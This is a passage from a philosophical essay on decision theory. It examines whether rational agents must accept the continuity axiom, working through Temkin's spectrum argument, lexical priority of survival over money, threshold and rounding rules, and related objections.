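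Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this a challenging objection. In reply, they suggest that we can judge a single choice by a different standard from a policy, so refusing one gamble might be reasonable even if refusing them all would be irrational.

Some policies have to be judged differently from the single acts that make them up. Walking across a lawn once does no damage, but doing so every day kills the grass, because the harm comes only from the accumulation. The gambles are different because each adds one dollar and almost exactly the same risk, so 10,000 of them offer the same terms as one, on a larger scale. If those terms are good enough for the whole series, rejecting them for one gamble requires a reason.

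Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* discusses a famous case that shows what such a reason might look like. A colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson refused a bet with even chances of winning $200 and losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. He had a sensible-sounding reason, because over a hundred bets he could expect to win $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall was below half a per cent. In the gambles with death, repetition makes the bad result more likely rather than less likely, so someone who would accept the series but not the single gamble cannot give the colleague's reason.

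Even the colleague was not maximising expected utility. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the series. Part of this result holds without continuity. The earlier proof about sure losses shows that an agent will not refuse all 10,000 gambles if it satisfies the other axioms (with strong independence), foresees all the gambles, and ranks accepting them all above refusing them all. So the policy reply cannot help someone who wants to give up continuity but keep the other axioms.

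It can be right to treat one gamble differently from a series when the gains are useful only once they add up to enough. The patient who needs $10,000 for an operation has no use for a single dollar, and may reasonably refuse one gamble but accept 10,000. If the patient knows that all the offers are coming, however, they will accept each one, because each dollar helps pay for the operation. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would also distinguish the isolated gamble from the series, because the dollar is useful only as part of the total.

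Someone could still insist on considering each gamble separately, even with thousands more to come. Thoma criticizes a rival to expected utility theory that makes more room for aversion to risk, but her argument also applies here. She argues that if agents may choose how to group their decisions, the theory gives them less guidance, and what they do depends on the grouping. A person might sign a contract for all 10,000 gambles but turn down every one if they were offered separately. They would then gain or forgo $10,000 depending on how the gambles were offered. Road-crossing is also hard to see as an isolated decision, since most people do it every day.

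An agent who puts survival above any amount of money does not need the policy reply. They refuse both the contract and the instalments, and forgoing the $10,000 is consistent with their view, because they never thought it was worth a one in 100,000 risk of death. Jiborn's argument has more force against a moderate person, who thinks a dollar is too trivial to justify any risk of death but would run a small risk for something substantial. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz defend the moderate person's kind of refusal, since they ask only whether one may refuse to risk a very large loss for a small improvement. They are much less sympathetic to lexical priority, because they find it counter-intuitive that the slightest loss on the first scale should outweigh any gain on the second.

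The moderate person can escape Jiborn's argument by refusing large gains too. But the candy-bar example was persuasive partly because a candy bar is so little to risk one's life for, and someone who would also refuse a fortune at the same odds can no longer say they refuse because the gain is small.

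## Does accepting small trade-offs commit an agent to continuity everywhere?

Many people will risk a small loss for a small gain but refuse any risk of disaster for a similar gain. In 2001 the philosopher Larry Temkin argued that these attitudes conflict. If a long series of small losses ends in disaster, and someone is willing to gamble at each step, a few standard principles imply that they should also be willing to risk the disaster. Temkin's own proof fails, but others have repaired it. The repaired argument is harder to dismiss than the money pumps, because it starts from preferences that most opponents of continuity share.

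### Temkin's sequence

Temkin imagines a series of yearly incomes that starts at $1,000,001 and falls by a dollar at each step until it reaches zero. Someone who earns $1,000,000 would presumably risk dropping to $999,999 for a good enough chance of $1,000,001, and the same seems true at each later step. But many people feel that no chance of one more dollar, however high, would justify any risk of losing the whole income.

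The willingness to gamble at each step is called continuity for easy cases. For any three outcomes X, Y and Z, each slightly worse than the one before, it requires the agent to be indifferent between Y and some lottery pX + (1−p)Z, with p strictly between 0 and 1. Temkin claimed that this principle, transitivity and substitution are jointly inconsistent with refusing to take any risk, however small, of losing the whole income for one more dollar. Substitution is the part of strong independence that lets us replace a prize in a lottery with one the agent ranks equally, without changing how the agent ranks the lottery.

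Temkin, a longtime critic of transitivity, found substitution so hard to deny that he left readers with the impression that transitivity was the principle to give up. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that he made substitution look like the law of logic that lets us replace x with y in a formula when x = y. But two prizes can be equally good without being the same prize, and logic doesn't settle whether they contribute equally to a lottery's value.

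They also found a serious flaw in his proof. Temkin gave each income a utility V and treated continuity for easy cases as a set of equations, such as

V($1,000,000) = pV($1,000,001) + (1−p)V($999,999).

By using these equations, Temkin assumed that the agent ranks lotteries by a real-valued expected utility. The formula for the cut-off p* showed that any such agent satisfies continuity for all outcomes, however far apart, so he had assumed what he was trying to prove. He also didn't need substitution, because replacing one side of an equation with the other is algebra.

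### A proof with five outcomes

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz replaced this with a proof that makes no assumption about utilities. Let A, B, C, D and E be outcomes, each slightly worse than the one before, and let "~" mean that the agent is indifferent.

1. B ~ p₁A + (1−p₁)C, by continuity for easy cases.
2. C ~ p₂B + (1−p₂)D, for the same reason.
3. D ~ p₃C + (1−p₃)E, again for the same reason.
4. p₂B + (1−p₂)D ~ p₂B + (1−p₂)[p₃C + (1−p₃)E], by substituting line 3 for D.
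5. C ~ p₂B + (1−p₂)[p₃C + (1−p₃)E], by transitivity from lines 2 and 4.
6. p₁A + (1−p₁)C ~ p₁A + (1−p₁)[p₂B + (1−p₂)(p₃C + (1−p₃)E)], by substituting line 5 for C.
7. B ~ p₁A + (1−p₁)[p₂B + (1−p₂)(p₃C + (1−p₃)E)], by transitivity from lines 1 and 6.

If all three probabilities are 0.9, the lottery in line 7 gives A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.09, C with probability 0.009 and E with probability 0.001. The agent is indifferent between this lottery and B, even though the lottery's best prize is only slightly better than B and it carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of E. The same method works for a series of any length, so it also applies when the last outcome is a disaster.

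The proof doesn't require the steps to be small. One could apply it to the outcomes two candy bars, one candy bar, and death, but then "continuity for easy cases" would be the claim in dispute. The argument is interesting only when the steps are so small that the agent already accepts continuity at each one.

### How much risk does the argument permit?

Line 7 is slightly weaker than continuity, because the lottery includes B and C as well as A and E. The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen (2012) derived the stronger result, continuity for the extreme outcomes themselves. In the example with five outcomes, replacing the prizes B and C with A improves the lottery, so by independence the resulting lottery, 0.999A + 0.001E, is better than B. And 0.9A + 0.1E is worse than B, because B is exactly as good as 0.9A + 0.1C and E is worse than C. So A, B and E satisfy both halves of the Archimedean version.

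The same reasoning gives a formula for longer series. Let p(n) be a chance of the best outcome that is high enough to compensate for a risk of the nth outcome, and suppose that a chance of q is enough at every single step. Then

p(n+1) = p(n) + q − p(n)q.

Suppose a lottery gives the best outcome with probability p(n) and the nth outcome otherwise. We can replace the nth outcome with a second lottery that gives the best outcome with probability q and the next outcome down otherwise. Each such step multiplies the permitted risk, 1 − p(n), by 1 − q. If q is 0.9, the agent must accept a risk of 0.1 of the third outcome, 0.01 of the fourth and 0.001 of the fifth.

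Temkin's series has 1,000,002 incomes, so getting from the top to the bottom takes a million of these multiplications. With q at 0.9, the formula guarantees only that the agent accepts a risk of one in 10^1,000,000 of losing everything. But 0.9 is a strange value for this series, because it would make the loss of each dollar about nine times as bad as the loss before it. Someone who valued every dollar equally would need only q = 1/2, and the guaranteed risk would then be about one in 10^301,030.

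This person would accept far more risk than that. For them, losing $1,000,000 is a million times as bad as gaining a dollar is good, so they would accept any risk below one in 1,000,001. The formula gives a much smaller number because it uses the same q at every step, even though further down the series a smaller chance of the top income makes up for losing one more dollar. This person is indifferent between $999,999 and a gamble that pays $1,000,001 with probability 1/3 and $999,998 otherwise. At the next step the probability they need is 1/4, then 1/5, and so on. The permitted risk is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which is exactly one in 1,000,001 after a million steps.

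The argument therefore shows only that an agent who satisfies its premises must accept some risk of losing everything, and that risk may be too small to matter in practice. An agent who regarded each lost dollar as nine times worse than the last would satisfy every premise but would probably never face a risk small enough to accept.

### Giving up substitution

Decision theorists have disputed the substitution premise more than any of the others. One objection comes from G. E. Moore's view that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. If so, replacing one part with another that is equally good on its own might change the value of the whole. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this objection is hasty because the parts of a bundle exist together and can affect one another, whereas an agent only ever gets one of a lottery's prizes.

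They find a better objection in the economist Maurice Allais's work. Suppose someone who likes certainty is indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 90 per cent chance of $3,000. Now suppose they will get the option they choose only if a coin lands heads, and nothing if tails. By substitution, they should still be indifferent. But neither option is safe any more, so they might well prefer a 45 per cent chance of $3,000 to a 50 per cent chance of $1,000.

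Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, because it appears when the chances in both options fall by the same proportion. They disagree about how often it reflects people's real preferences. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) point out that random mistakes in people's choices can produce the same pattern. They used valuations instead of choices in an online experiment with 900 participants, and found no evidence of a systematic preference of this kind. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply with a stricter test based on pairs of choices, which they prove is unbiased under standard models of random choice. Applying it to existing experimental data, they still find the effect to be "highly prevalent". So many people probably do violate substitution, but whether it is reasonable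 to do so is a separate question.

Even if they are, Allais's examples may not help against this argument. They rely on a large difference between the prizes, such as $3,000 and nothing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have a second, slightly longer proof in which they only replace an outcome with a lottery on its two neighbours. In Temkin's series those neighbours are two dollars apart, and it is hard to see why anyone would care much about certainty with so little at stake.

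Still, an agent who gives up substitution can accept every small gamble and refuse the extreme one. Suppose an agent values every dollar equally but gives extra weight to certainty. In a gamble between two prizes, it treats the chance of the better prize as nine-tenths of the true figure, unless that prize is certain. This agent will gamble at suitable odds at each step of the series. For example, it is indifferent between a certain $500,000 and a gamble that pays $500,001 with probability 5/9 and $499,999 otherwise. But a lottery that pays either $1,000,001 or nothing is never worth more than about $900,001 to it, so it would keep a certain $1,000,000 however high the chance of winning, short of certainty. It will still risk getting nothing when the certain sum is smaller, since it would give up a certain $500,000 for the same lottery if the chance of winning were above about 56 per cent.

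These preferences are complete and transitive, and they fit what many people say about risking disaster for trivial gains. However, the agent refuses the extreme gamble only because its $1,000,000 is certain. If there is any chance that it will lose its whole income anyway, neither option is certain, and the nine-tenths factor applies to both. The agent will then accept a further risk of just under one in a million for one more dollar, as would someone who gives certainty no special weight. Since nobody's income or survival is ever certain, this agent would hardly ever refuse such a gamble in practice.

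Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also give an argument that doesn't use substitution. They extend continuity for easy cases to cover lotteries as well as outcomes, and assume that anything level with a slightly worse outcome is itself slightly worse. In the example with five outcomes, D is level with a lottery on C and E. Like D, this lottery is slightly worse than C. By the extended principle, C is level with a lottery that gives either B or the lottery on C and E. Like C, this larger lottery is slightly worse than B, so B is level with a lottery that gives either A or the larger lottery and therefore carries some risk of E.

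They conclude that substitution is not essential to the problem. But the extended principle requires much of what substitution requires. Under it, the agent must gamble on a lottery that contains a small risk of disaster as readily as on an ordinary outcome of about the same value. The agent who gives extra weight to certainty would reject this for the same reason it rejects substitution.

### Stefánsson's trade-off principles

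Stefánsson, who rejects independence on other grounds, reaches a similar conclusion from principles that are harder for some agents to reject. He considers agents who, when no risk is involved, want as much as possible of some continuous quantity, such as a person who wants to maximise lifetime income or a social planner who wants to maximise total welfare.

Stefánsson replaces independence with a principle he calls downward trade-off. Suppose a lottery gives either a good outcome or a bad one, and the bad one becomes one step worse. Under this principle, the change can be exactly offset by raising the chance of the good outcome without making it certain. He finds this plausible because the steps can be tiny and probabilities can be adjusted as finely as one likes.

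Continuity for easy cases implies that the agent is indifferent between the second-best outcome and some lottery over the best and the third-best. We can lower the bad prize one step at a time until it is the worst outcome of all, raising the chance of the best outcome at each step enough to keep the agent indifferent. Because indifference is transitive, the agent is also indifferent between the second-best outcome and the final lottery, which gives either the best outcome or the worst. By adding a corresponding principle for improvements to the good prize, Stefánsson derives continuity for every set of three outcomes.

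Many people who violate independence in the way Allais described can still accept downward trade-off. If the weight they give to a good outcome rises smoothly as its chance approaches certainty, some increase in the chance will always be enough. The agent in the last example violates the principle because its weights jump from nine-tenths to one at certainty. So Allais's examples alone don't give anyone a reason to reject continuity. For that, a person would also need to care about the difference between certainty and near-certainty however small it became.

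Stefánsson grants that one could treat downward trade-off as structural, in Suppes's sense, because it requires a series of outcomes without large gaps between them. An opponent of continuity could then reply that some outcomes are separated by a gap that no change in probability can offset.

### Is one of the steps infinitely large?

Lexicographic agents satisfy substitution and transitivity, so they have to deny continuity for easy cases. If an investor puts avoiding ruin first, and ruin means having no income at all, continuity fails at the last step, from $1 to nothing. The investor would keep a certain income of $1 rather than take any gamble between $2 and nothing, however small the chance of nothing, because losing the last dollar is infinitely worse for them than losing any other.

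Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that Temkin's series contains a step like this. Food matters more than travel, but few people would refuse every trade between a slightly worse diet and a much better life in other ways. This counts against the suggestion that income stands for several goods, such as food, housing and travel, some of which take absolute priority over others. A top-priority good that came only in whole units, with 1 for being alive and 0 for being dead, would never be affected by a small loss, but most of the things people care about vary by degrees.

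Even the gap between a candy bar and death can be divided into small steps, because dying today is the last in a series of ever-shorter lives. Suppose the person with the candy bars can expect to live another forty years, or about 21 million minutes. They would presumably accept some risk of losing one minute of life for a second candy bar, and at each later step some risk of losing one more minute for a chance of getting one back. If they also accept substitution and transitivity, they must accept some risk of dying today for the second bar, unless they hold that losing some particular minute is infinitely worse than losing the one before. If they think the bar is worth a minute of life and value every minute equally, they should accept a risk of up to about one in 21 million.

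### The border of a satisfactory life

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the best response is to deny continuity for easy cases. Somewhere in Temkin's series, the incomes stop being satisfactory. Someone whose income is just above this border may see no reason to risk an unsatisfactory life for a small improvement. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne objects that the incomes on either side of the border differ by only a dollar, so it seems irrational to care much about crossing it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that people judge whether an outcome is good enough, as well as how it compares with others, and that it doesn't seem irrational to care about having a good enough life.

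Stefánsson develops a similar idea for catastrophes. His example has ten levels of outcome, from O₁, a catastrophe, to O₁₀, the best. He restricts continuity for easy cases and downward trade-off so that they don't apply to steps into the catastrophe, which stops the derivation at O₂. He then adds a condition that the agent will accept some risk of catastrophe, but only for an improvement of at least seven levels. The agent would take a small enough risk to rise from O₂ to O₉ or from O₃ to O₁₀, but no risk to rise from O₉ to O₁₀. Stefánsson shows that these conditions are consistent, and he considers it too extreme to refuse every such risk no matter how large the improvement.

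An agent that accepts substitution cannot hold this moderate position. Since continuity holds among the outcomes that are not catastrophic, the agent is indifferent between O₉ and some lottery on O₁₀ and O₃. It is also indifferent between O₃ and some lottery on O₁₀ and O₁, because the improvement from O₃ to O₁₀ is large enough to justify a small risk. If we substitute this second lottery for O₃ in the first, the agent is indifferent between O₉ and a lottery on O₁₀ and O₁, which it was supposed to refuse at any odds.

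If an agent satisfies substitution, and continuity holds among the safe outcomes, it must either accept some risk of catastrophe for every improvement or accept none for any improvement. A theorem from Shakerinava and colleagues describes the agent that accepts none. If independence holds for all lotteries but continuity holds only among the safe ones, the agent ranks lotteries first by their probability of safety and uses expected utility among the safe outcomes only to break ties.

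The consequences are especially strange when the border falls between two nearly identical outcomes. Suppose an agent regards $30,000 a year as satisfactory and $29,999 as unsatisfactory, and refuses any risk of falling below $30,000 to gain a dollar. If it satisfies strong independence, and continuity among the satisfactory incomes, it must also refuse any such risk to gain far more. It would keep $30,000 rather than accept a lottery that paid $29,999 with a probability of one in a trillion and $1,000,000 otherwise. Adding a second border, say at $200,000, could make the agent willing to risk getting $29,999 for a chance at $200,000 or more, but it would still refuse that risk for $199,999.

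So someone who wants to care about the border without giving it this kind of absolute priority has to reject both substitution and continuity for easy cases.

### Does it help if the border is vague?

Hardly anyone thinks that life becomes unsatisfactory at exactly $29,999. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use this vagueness to explain why continuity for easy cases seems true at every step, since there is no income at which the principle clearly fails. They compare the argument with the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that is not a heap, but if it never did, a single grain would be a heap.

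*Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas 2021) shows how to turn arguments like Temkin's, which reach an implausible conclusion by many small steps, into sorites arguments. We can apply this method here by calling an income "riskable" if a person with $1,000,000 should accept some risk of it for the sake of one more dollar. An income of $999,999 is riskable. If an income is riskable, it seems that the income a dollar lower must be too. It follows that an income of nothing is riskable. On this view, "riskable" is vague in the same way as "heap", and we should reject the conclusion for the same reason.

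The philosophers Derek Parfit and Stuart Rachels objected that sorites arguments differ from arguments about value, because each step in a sorites is supposed to make no difference, whereas each step in an argument about value is often supposed to make things better. Thomas answers by inventing a relation between pleasures. One pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has more total intensity over time. Starting from an ecstatic pleasure, we can repeatedly make it slightly less intense but much longer. Each new pleasure seems to outdo the last, until we conclude that a very long but barely noticeable pleasure outdoes the ecstatic one. This argument fails only because it is vague which pleasures count as ecstatic, even though each step is supposed to make a difference.

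Thomas also explains why the individual steps seem so convincing. According to supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise. Each way of making "satisfactory" precise puts the border at a single place among the million steps in Temkin's series, so continuity at any given step is true on nearly all of these ways. An argument with a few such nearly true premises is reliable, but one with a million may not be.

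This is a good explanation of why people might accept continuity at every step even if it fails somewhere, but it does less to make the failure seem reasonable. Little depends on where "tall" begins, whereas a precise border for "satisfactory" would lead an agent who accepts independence to give up a nearly certain $1,000,000 because of a minute risk of ending up a dollar below the border. If this would be absurd wherever the border was, it is just as absurd when the border's location is indeterminate.

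### Two conceptions of value

Jensen doubts that Temkin's puzzle is genuine. The formal result depends only on how the agent ranks the outcomes, whereas Temkin's intuitions concern the size of the gains and losses. According to Jensen, Temkin relies on two incompatible conceptions of how value adds up, and each makes one of his principles implausible. Jensen concludes that the result is an unsurprising corollary of expected utility theory.

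This might apply to the incomes. If each dollar adds a similar, finite amount of value, losing all of them is about a million times as bad as losing one. It then makes sense to accept a risk of just under one in a million of losing them all in exchange for an extra dollar, and someone who refuses every such risk seems not to appreciate how small a probability can be. If having too little income is infinitely worse than having enough, refusing every risk makes sense, but then the step from enough to too little is not an easy case.

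Jensen's diagnosis doesn't settle which conception of value is right, so it can't show that everyone must accept continuity. But people who reject the axiom often describe losses that can be divided into small parts, like money or years of life, and they are usually willing to gamble with each part. Unless they give up substitution, they need to explain why one of those parts matters infinitely more than the part next to it.

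## Do lower-priority goals ever affect a lexicographic agent's choices?

If someone cares infinitely more about one thing than another and ranks lotteries accordingly, the less important thing will hardly ever affect their choices. It only breaks exact ties in expected utility for the more important thing, and exact ties are rare.

### Why exact ties are rare

Someone who puts survival first and income second has to choose between two jobs for the coming year. Job A pays $40,000 and leaves them a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the year. Job B pays $400,000, but the chance of survival is lower by one in a trillion. At the US government's figure of $14.2 million per death, the extra risk is valued at about a seven-hundredth of a cent. They must still take job A, even if job B paid $400 million. Income affects their choice only if the two chances of survival are exactly equal.

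We can picture the lotteries on three outcomes (death, a year on $40,000 and a year on $400,000) as points in a triangle, with one outcome at each corner. Lotteries with the same chance of death lie on a straight line across the triangle. A line has no area, so if we fix one lottery and pick another at random from the triangle, the probability that they tie on survival is zero. With more outcomes, the lotteries that tie with a given one on the first scale form a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the whole space, which therefore has zero volume.

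The standard counterexample to continuity falls in one of these slices. The person choosing between one candy bar and two, certain to survive either way, is on the edge of the triangle where the chance of death is zero. Their liking for candy decides the choice there, but has no influence once the options carry even slightly different risks of death.

If the first goal has only two values, ties are common when outcomes are certain, but they disappear under risk. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider a scale that assigns 1 to life and 0 to death. When the agent knows exactly how things will turn out, every outcome in which it survives gets the same score, so the second goal ranks them all. Under risk, the expected value on this scale is the probability of survival, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and the slightest difference in it overrides any difference on the second goal.

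Smith gives an everyday example in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. A friend has a headache, and a short drive to the pharmacy for painkillers has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone. Suppose a death scores −1 on the higher-priority scale and a headache scores −1 on the lower-priority scale. The drive then has an expected score of −0.00000001 on the higher-priority scale, while staying at home scores 0. The agent must therefore stay at home, no matter how many friends have headaches.

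### In practice, an ordinary maximiser

In *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Academian (2010) concludes that giving up continuity makes almost no practical difference, because exact ties on the higher-priority goal have zero probability and people couldn't detect them anyway. Academian therefore advises anyone attracted to lexicographic utility to use the ordinary theory.

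The post also proposes a reading of the axioms under which lexicographic agents can satisfy them. On the harshest reading of continuity, someone who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green ones. Academian doesn't think rationality requires this. Under the "contextual strength" reading, the four axioms apply only to strong preferences, meaning those comparable, in some non-zero ratio, to the strongest preferences in the context. A preference about socks is strong if only socks and ice cream are at stake, but not if the possible outcomes include immortality and human extinction, where the agent counts as indifferent to sock colour for the purposes of the theorem. The agent has a utility function for each context and uses the one for socks and ice cream only to break ties in the larger context.

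This reading is mathematically sound, because an agent's rankings on its first scale alone follow a single real-valued expected utility and so satisfy all four axioms. But it preserves continuity only by excluding the preferences in dispute. The agent still prefers green socks and still refuses to give up any chance of immortality for them. This combination violates continuity when the axiom is applied to all of the agent's preferences.

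How much satisfying the axiom would change an agent's choices also depends on how the agent satisfies it. The survival-first job seeker could stop caring about income, which would change almost none of their choices. Or they could give income some finite weight against survival, and then they would take job B, make the pharmacy drive and accept thousands of other small risks. Academian's argument shows only that the first change would barely affect the agent's choices. People who defend continuity by pointing to busy roads and air bags want the agent to make the second change.

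### Always something better to do

Liron, a reader replying to Academian, started from the same fact and concluded that such values are irrational. Liron argued that if A is infinitely preferable to B, then even the least promising plan for promoting A is better than B. An agent given a wrapped box with B inside wouldn't spend any effort on opening it, because it would do better to flap its arms in case the butterfly effect raised the chance of A by one in 10^100.

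Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, makes a similar point about charity. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose someone who holds this view is choosing whether to donate to poverty relief or an art school. If any chance of a new masterpiece takes priority, the art school should get all the money. Any given person has some chance, however small, of producing a masterpiece if trained and paid, so the search for masterpieces could use every charitable donation in the world and more.

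The same problem arises when the agent can research its options before choosing. Suppose jobs A and B look equally safe, but the agent thinks research is equally likely to show that B is safer by one in a million or more dangerous by the same amount. If it chooses now, both jobs offer the same chance of survival. Doing the research and then taking the safer job raises that chance by one in two million on average. Research is therefore better than choosing now, even if it takes up every evening for a year and costs most of the agent's savings, provided that it does not itself endanger the agent. Income can matter only if the two jobs tie in safety with each other and with every available way of finding out more.

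Another commenter, CronoDAS, suggested that noise might limit this. In theory, a cup of coffee never quite cools to room temperature, but the difference soon becomes too small to distinguish from the thermometer's random fluctuations. An agent might likewise treat two options as tied once the difference between them on the first scale was smaller than the noise in its estimates. Academian replied that this would work only if the agent somehow knew that more thinking could not reduce the noise. Even then, if the agent's best estimate, after allowing for all its uncertainty, favours job A by one in a trillion, A has the higher expected score on the first scale, so the options are not tied.

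A survival-first agent would eventually stop deliberating, because someone who researches jobs for too long may run out of money for food or medicine. It would stop when further research would endanger it more than the results could help. But it would never stop merely because it was tired of research and wanted to enjoy its income.

### Ignoring differences below a threshold

The obvious way to give the second goal more influence is to let it decide whenever the difference on the first is small. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) called such a rule a lexicographic semiorder and noted that it is especially appealing when information about the first criterion is noisy. In his example, an employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer hires the higher-scoring of two candidates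 if their scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one.

The rule leads to cycles. Suppose the threshold is 1, and an agent can choose from three options:

| Option | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 0.6 | 2 |
| R | 1.2 | 1 |

P and Q differ by only 0.6 on the first goal, so the agent uses the second and prefers P. Q and R also differ by 0.6, so it prefers Q to R. But P and R differ by 1.2, above the threshold, so it prefers R to P. Whichever option it picks, it prefers one of the others, so it is open to the same money pump as the dean's job candidate. Changing the threshold would not prevent this, because a series of steps below any threshold can add up to a difference above it.

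Tversky tried to produce such cycles in the laboratory. He offered Harvard undergraduates gambles with chances of winning from 7/24 to 11/24 and prizes that fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chances rose. A spinner showed the chances without numbers, so small differences were hard to see. From 18 students he selected eight whose choices in a preliminary session fitted the predicted pattern, and six of them then produced cycles. They tended to choose the larger prize when the chances were similar and the better chance when the chances were far apart. One student described this policy accurately but doubted that it would make his preferences intransitive.

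Later researchers have questioned how common this is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. In four studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycles that one prominent rule of this type predicts. Most participants combined a gamble's attributes, so two changes too small to matter separately could together reverse a preference. These findings suggest that people do not usually choose between gambles by considering one attribute at a time, though they provide little evidence about how anyone ranks money against survival.

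Another problem for thresholds, raised by Huemer, is that the right choice can depend on whether we count one gift or two. Suppose a chance of a masterpiece takes priority over poverty relief only if it is above one per cent. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has a 0.9 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece with that support. If we consider the gifts separately, each is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But if we consider them as a single gift of $20,000, the chance of a masterpiece is about 1.8 per cent, so the gift takes priority over any amount of poverty relief.

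### Ignoring improbable outcomes

A related repair is to ignore very improbable outcomes. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance about risk, and Smith credits him with using a probability threshold to do this. If the agent ignores every outcome with a probability below 0.00000002, the fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy no longer counts, and the friend can have the painkillers.

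In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities has serious drawbacks. The agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both are below the threshold, which is strange for someone who puts survival above everything else. What the agent ignores also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Smith imagines a huge pile of painkillers, one of which is poisoned. If we list a separate outcome for each pill a friend might swallow, every outcome is extremely improbable, and the agent would have to ignore them all.

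Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. Presumably a fatal crash on a short, careful drive would be abnormal, but drawing the one bad pill would not be. This may be a sensible way to think about risk, but it abandons the theorem's framework, in which a lottery consists only of outcomes and their probabilities. Two options with the same outcomes and probabilities could now rank differently.

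### Rounding to a grid

Rounding the first-goal scores avoids the cycles. Suppose the agent rounds each expected score down to a whole number, compares the rounded scores, and uses the second goal to break ties. P and Q both round to 0, and R rounds to 1. The agent therefore ranks R first, then P, then Q, and its preferences stay transitive no matter how many options we add.

But they violate independence. The agent prefers P to Q because both round down to 0 on the first goal and P is better on the second. Mixing each with R reverses this preference. The lottery 0.2P + 0.8R has an expected first-goal score of 0.96, which rounds down to 0, while 0.2Q + 0.8R has a score of 1.08, which rounds down to 1, so the agent prefers the lottery that contains Q. Suppose chance will give the agent R with probability 0.8 and otherwise let it choose between P and Q. Beforehand it wants to choose Q, but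 it will prefer P if it gets the choice.

An agent who rounds is also still sensitive to tiny differences, though only at a few arbitrary points. If the survival chances of two jobs fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, a gap of one in a trillion still decides between them, whatever the jobs pay.

Hausner's theorem implies that no better rule of this kind is available. For income to influence choices between jobs that differ slightly in safety, the agent must either put income on the top scale, at some rate of exchange with survival, or violate one of the other axioms. Putting income on the top scale means that survival no longer has absolute priority over it. Otherwise, the axiom violated is transitivity if the rule uses thresholds and independence if it uses a grid.

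### Symmetry, deadlines and settled goals

The claim that ties have zero probability assumes that options are scattered across the whole space of lotteries, but real options need not be. A shop might offer the same model of car in red and in blue, and a buyer might have no reason to think that either colour is safer. By symmetry, the buyer's probability of survival is then exactly the same with either car, so a buyer who puts survival first can still choose the blue one because they prefer the colour.

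Such cases are less common than they seem, because whatever makes one option better on the second goal usually affects the first as well. A higher salary pays for better medical care, and a pleasant job may be good for the heart. A survival-first agent would often pursue money and comfort for the sake of survival, so it might appear to be acting on its second goal when it is acting on its first.

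Deadlines help lower-priority goals affect choices by ending the search for more evidence. Academian gives the example of a bidder in the last seconds of two simultaneous online auctions for socks, who hasn't worked out which colour would do more for their chances of immortality. Academian thinks it would not be irrational for the bidder to choose by colour. This is right if the bidder's evidence is the same for both pairs. The same can happen with two jobs if the applicant has to answer today and knows only that both are in occupations with the same published death rate. But a deadline doesn't create a tie where the evidence already favours one side. If the applicant also knows that one job has a slightly longer commute, their best estimates of the two risks will differ a little, and a lexicographic agent who puts survival first will take the job with the lower estimate.

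The second goal has most influence when the choice cannot affect the first. Academian imagines an agent that wants a light to be as bright as possible and, after that, as red as possible. If it knows that it can't make the light any brighter, it will focus on making it redder. An investor whose first goal was to reach a certain level of wealth by the end of the year is in a similar position once the year ends. All the options are then equally good by the first goal, so the second determines every later choice.

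The philosopher John Rawls, who popularised the term "lexical priority", allowed for this in his theory of justice. In a passage quoted in Whitfield's *The Priority of Liberty*, he explains that a principle has no role until those before it "are either fully met or do not apply". If a society can fully secure the basic liberties, later principles can guide many of its choices. But this depends on treating the liberties as secure once they are secure enough for practical purposes. If the society had to maximise the probability that they were fully met, it could always spend a little more on guarding against a coup, and would have to do so before applying the later principles.

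People who object to continuity usually cite goals like survival, avoiding ruin and preventing catastrophes. Unlike the brightness of the light, these goals are never fully secured, and almost anything a person does could affect them slightly.

### Irrational, or merely rare?

A lexicographic agent that puts survival first would live an odd life, but not because it violates continuity. An agent that cares only about survival would also refuse the pharmacy drive, turn down job B and spend its evenings on research, and it satisfies all four axioms because it maximises expected value on a single scale. The lexicographic agent differs only in having a preference when options are exactly tied on survival, so if its extreme caution is irrational, the continuity axiom doesn't account for that.

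Liron's objection was that such values make an agent less effective and add complexity for no benefit. But pursuing the second goal never reduces what the agent achieves on the first, and in the rare cases where options tie on the first goal, the second leads the agent to one it likes better. The agent gets much less of its second goal than it could by making trade-offs, but it would count those trade-offs as losses. A preference that seldom affects behaviour may be useless to a theorist who wants a simple model, but that doesn't make it a mistake to have such a preference.

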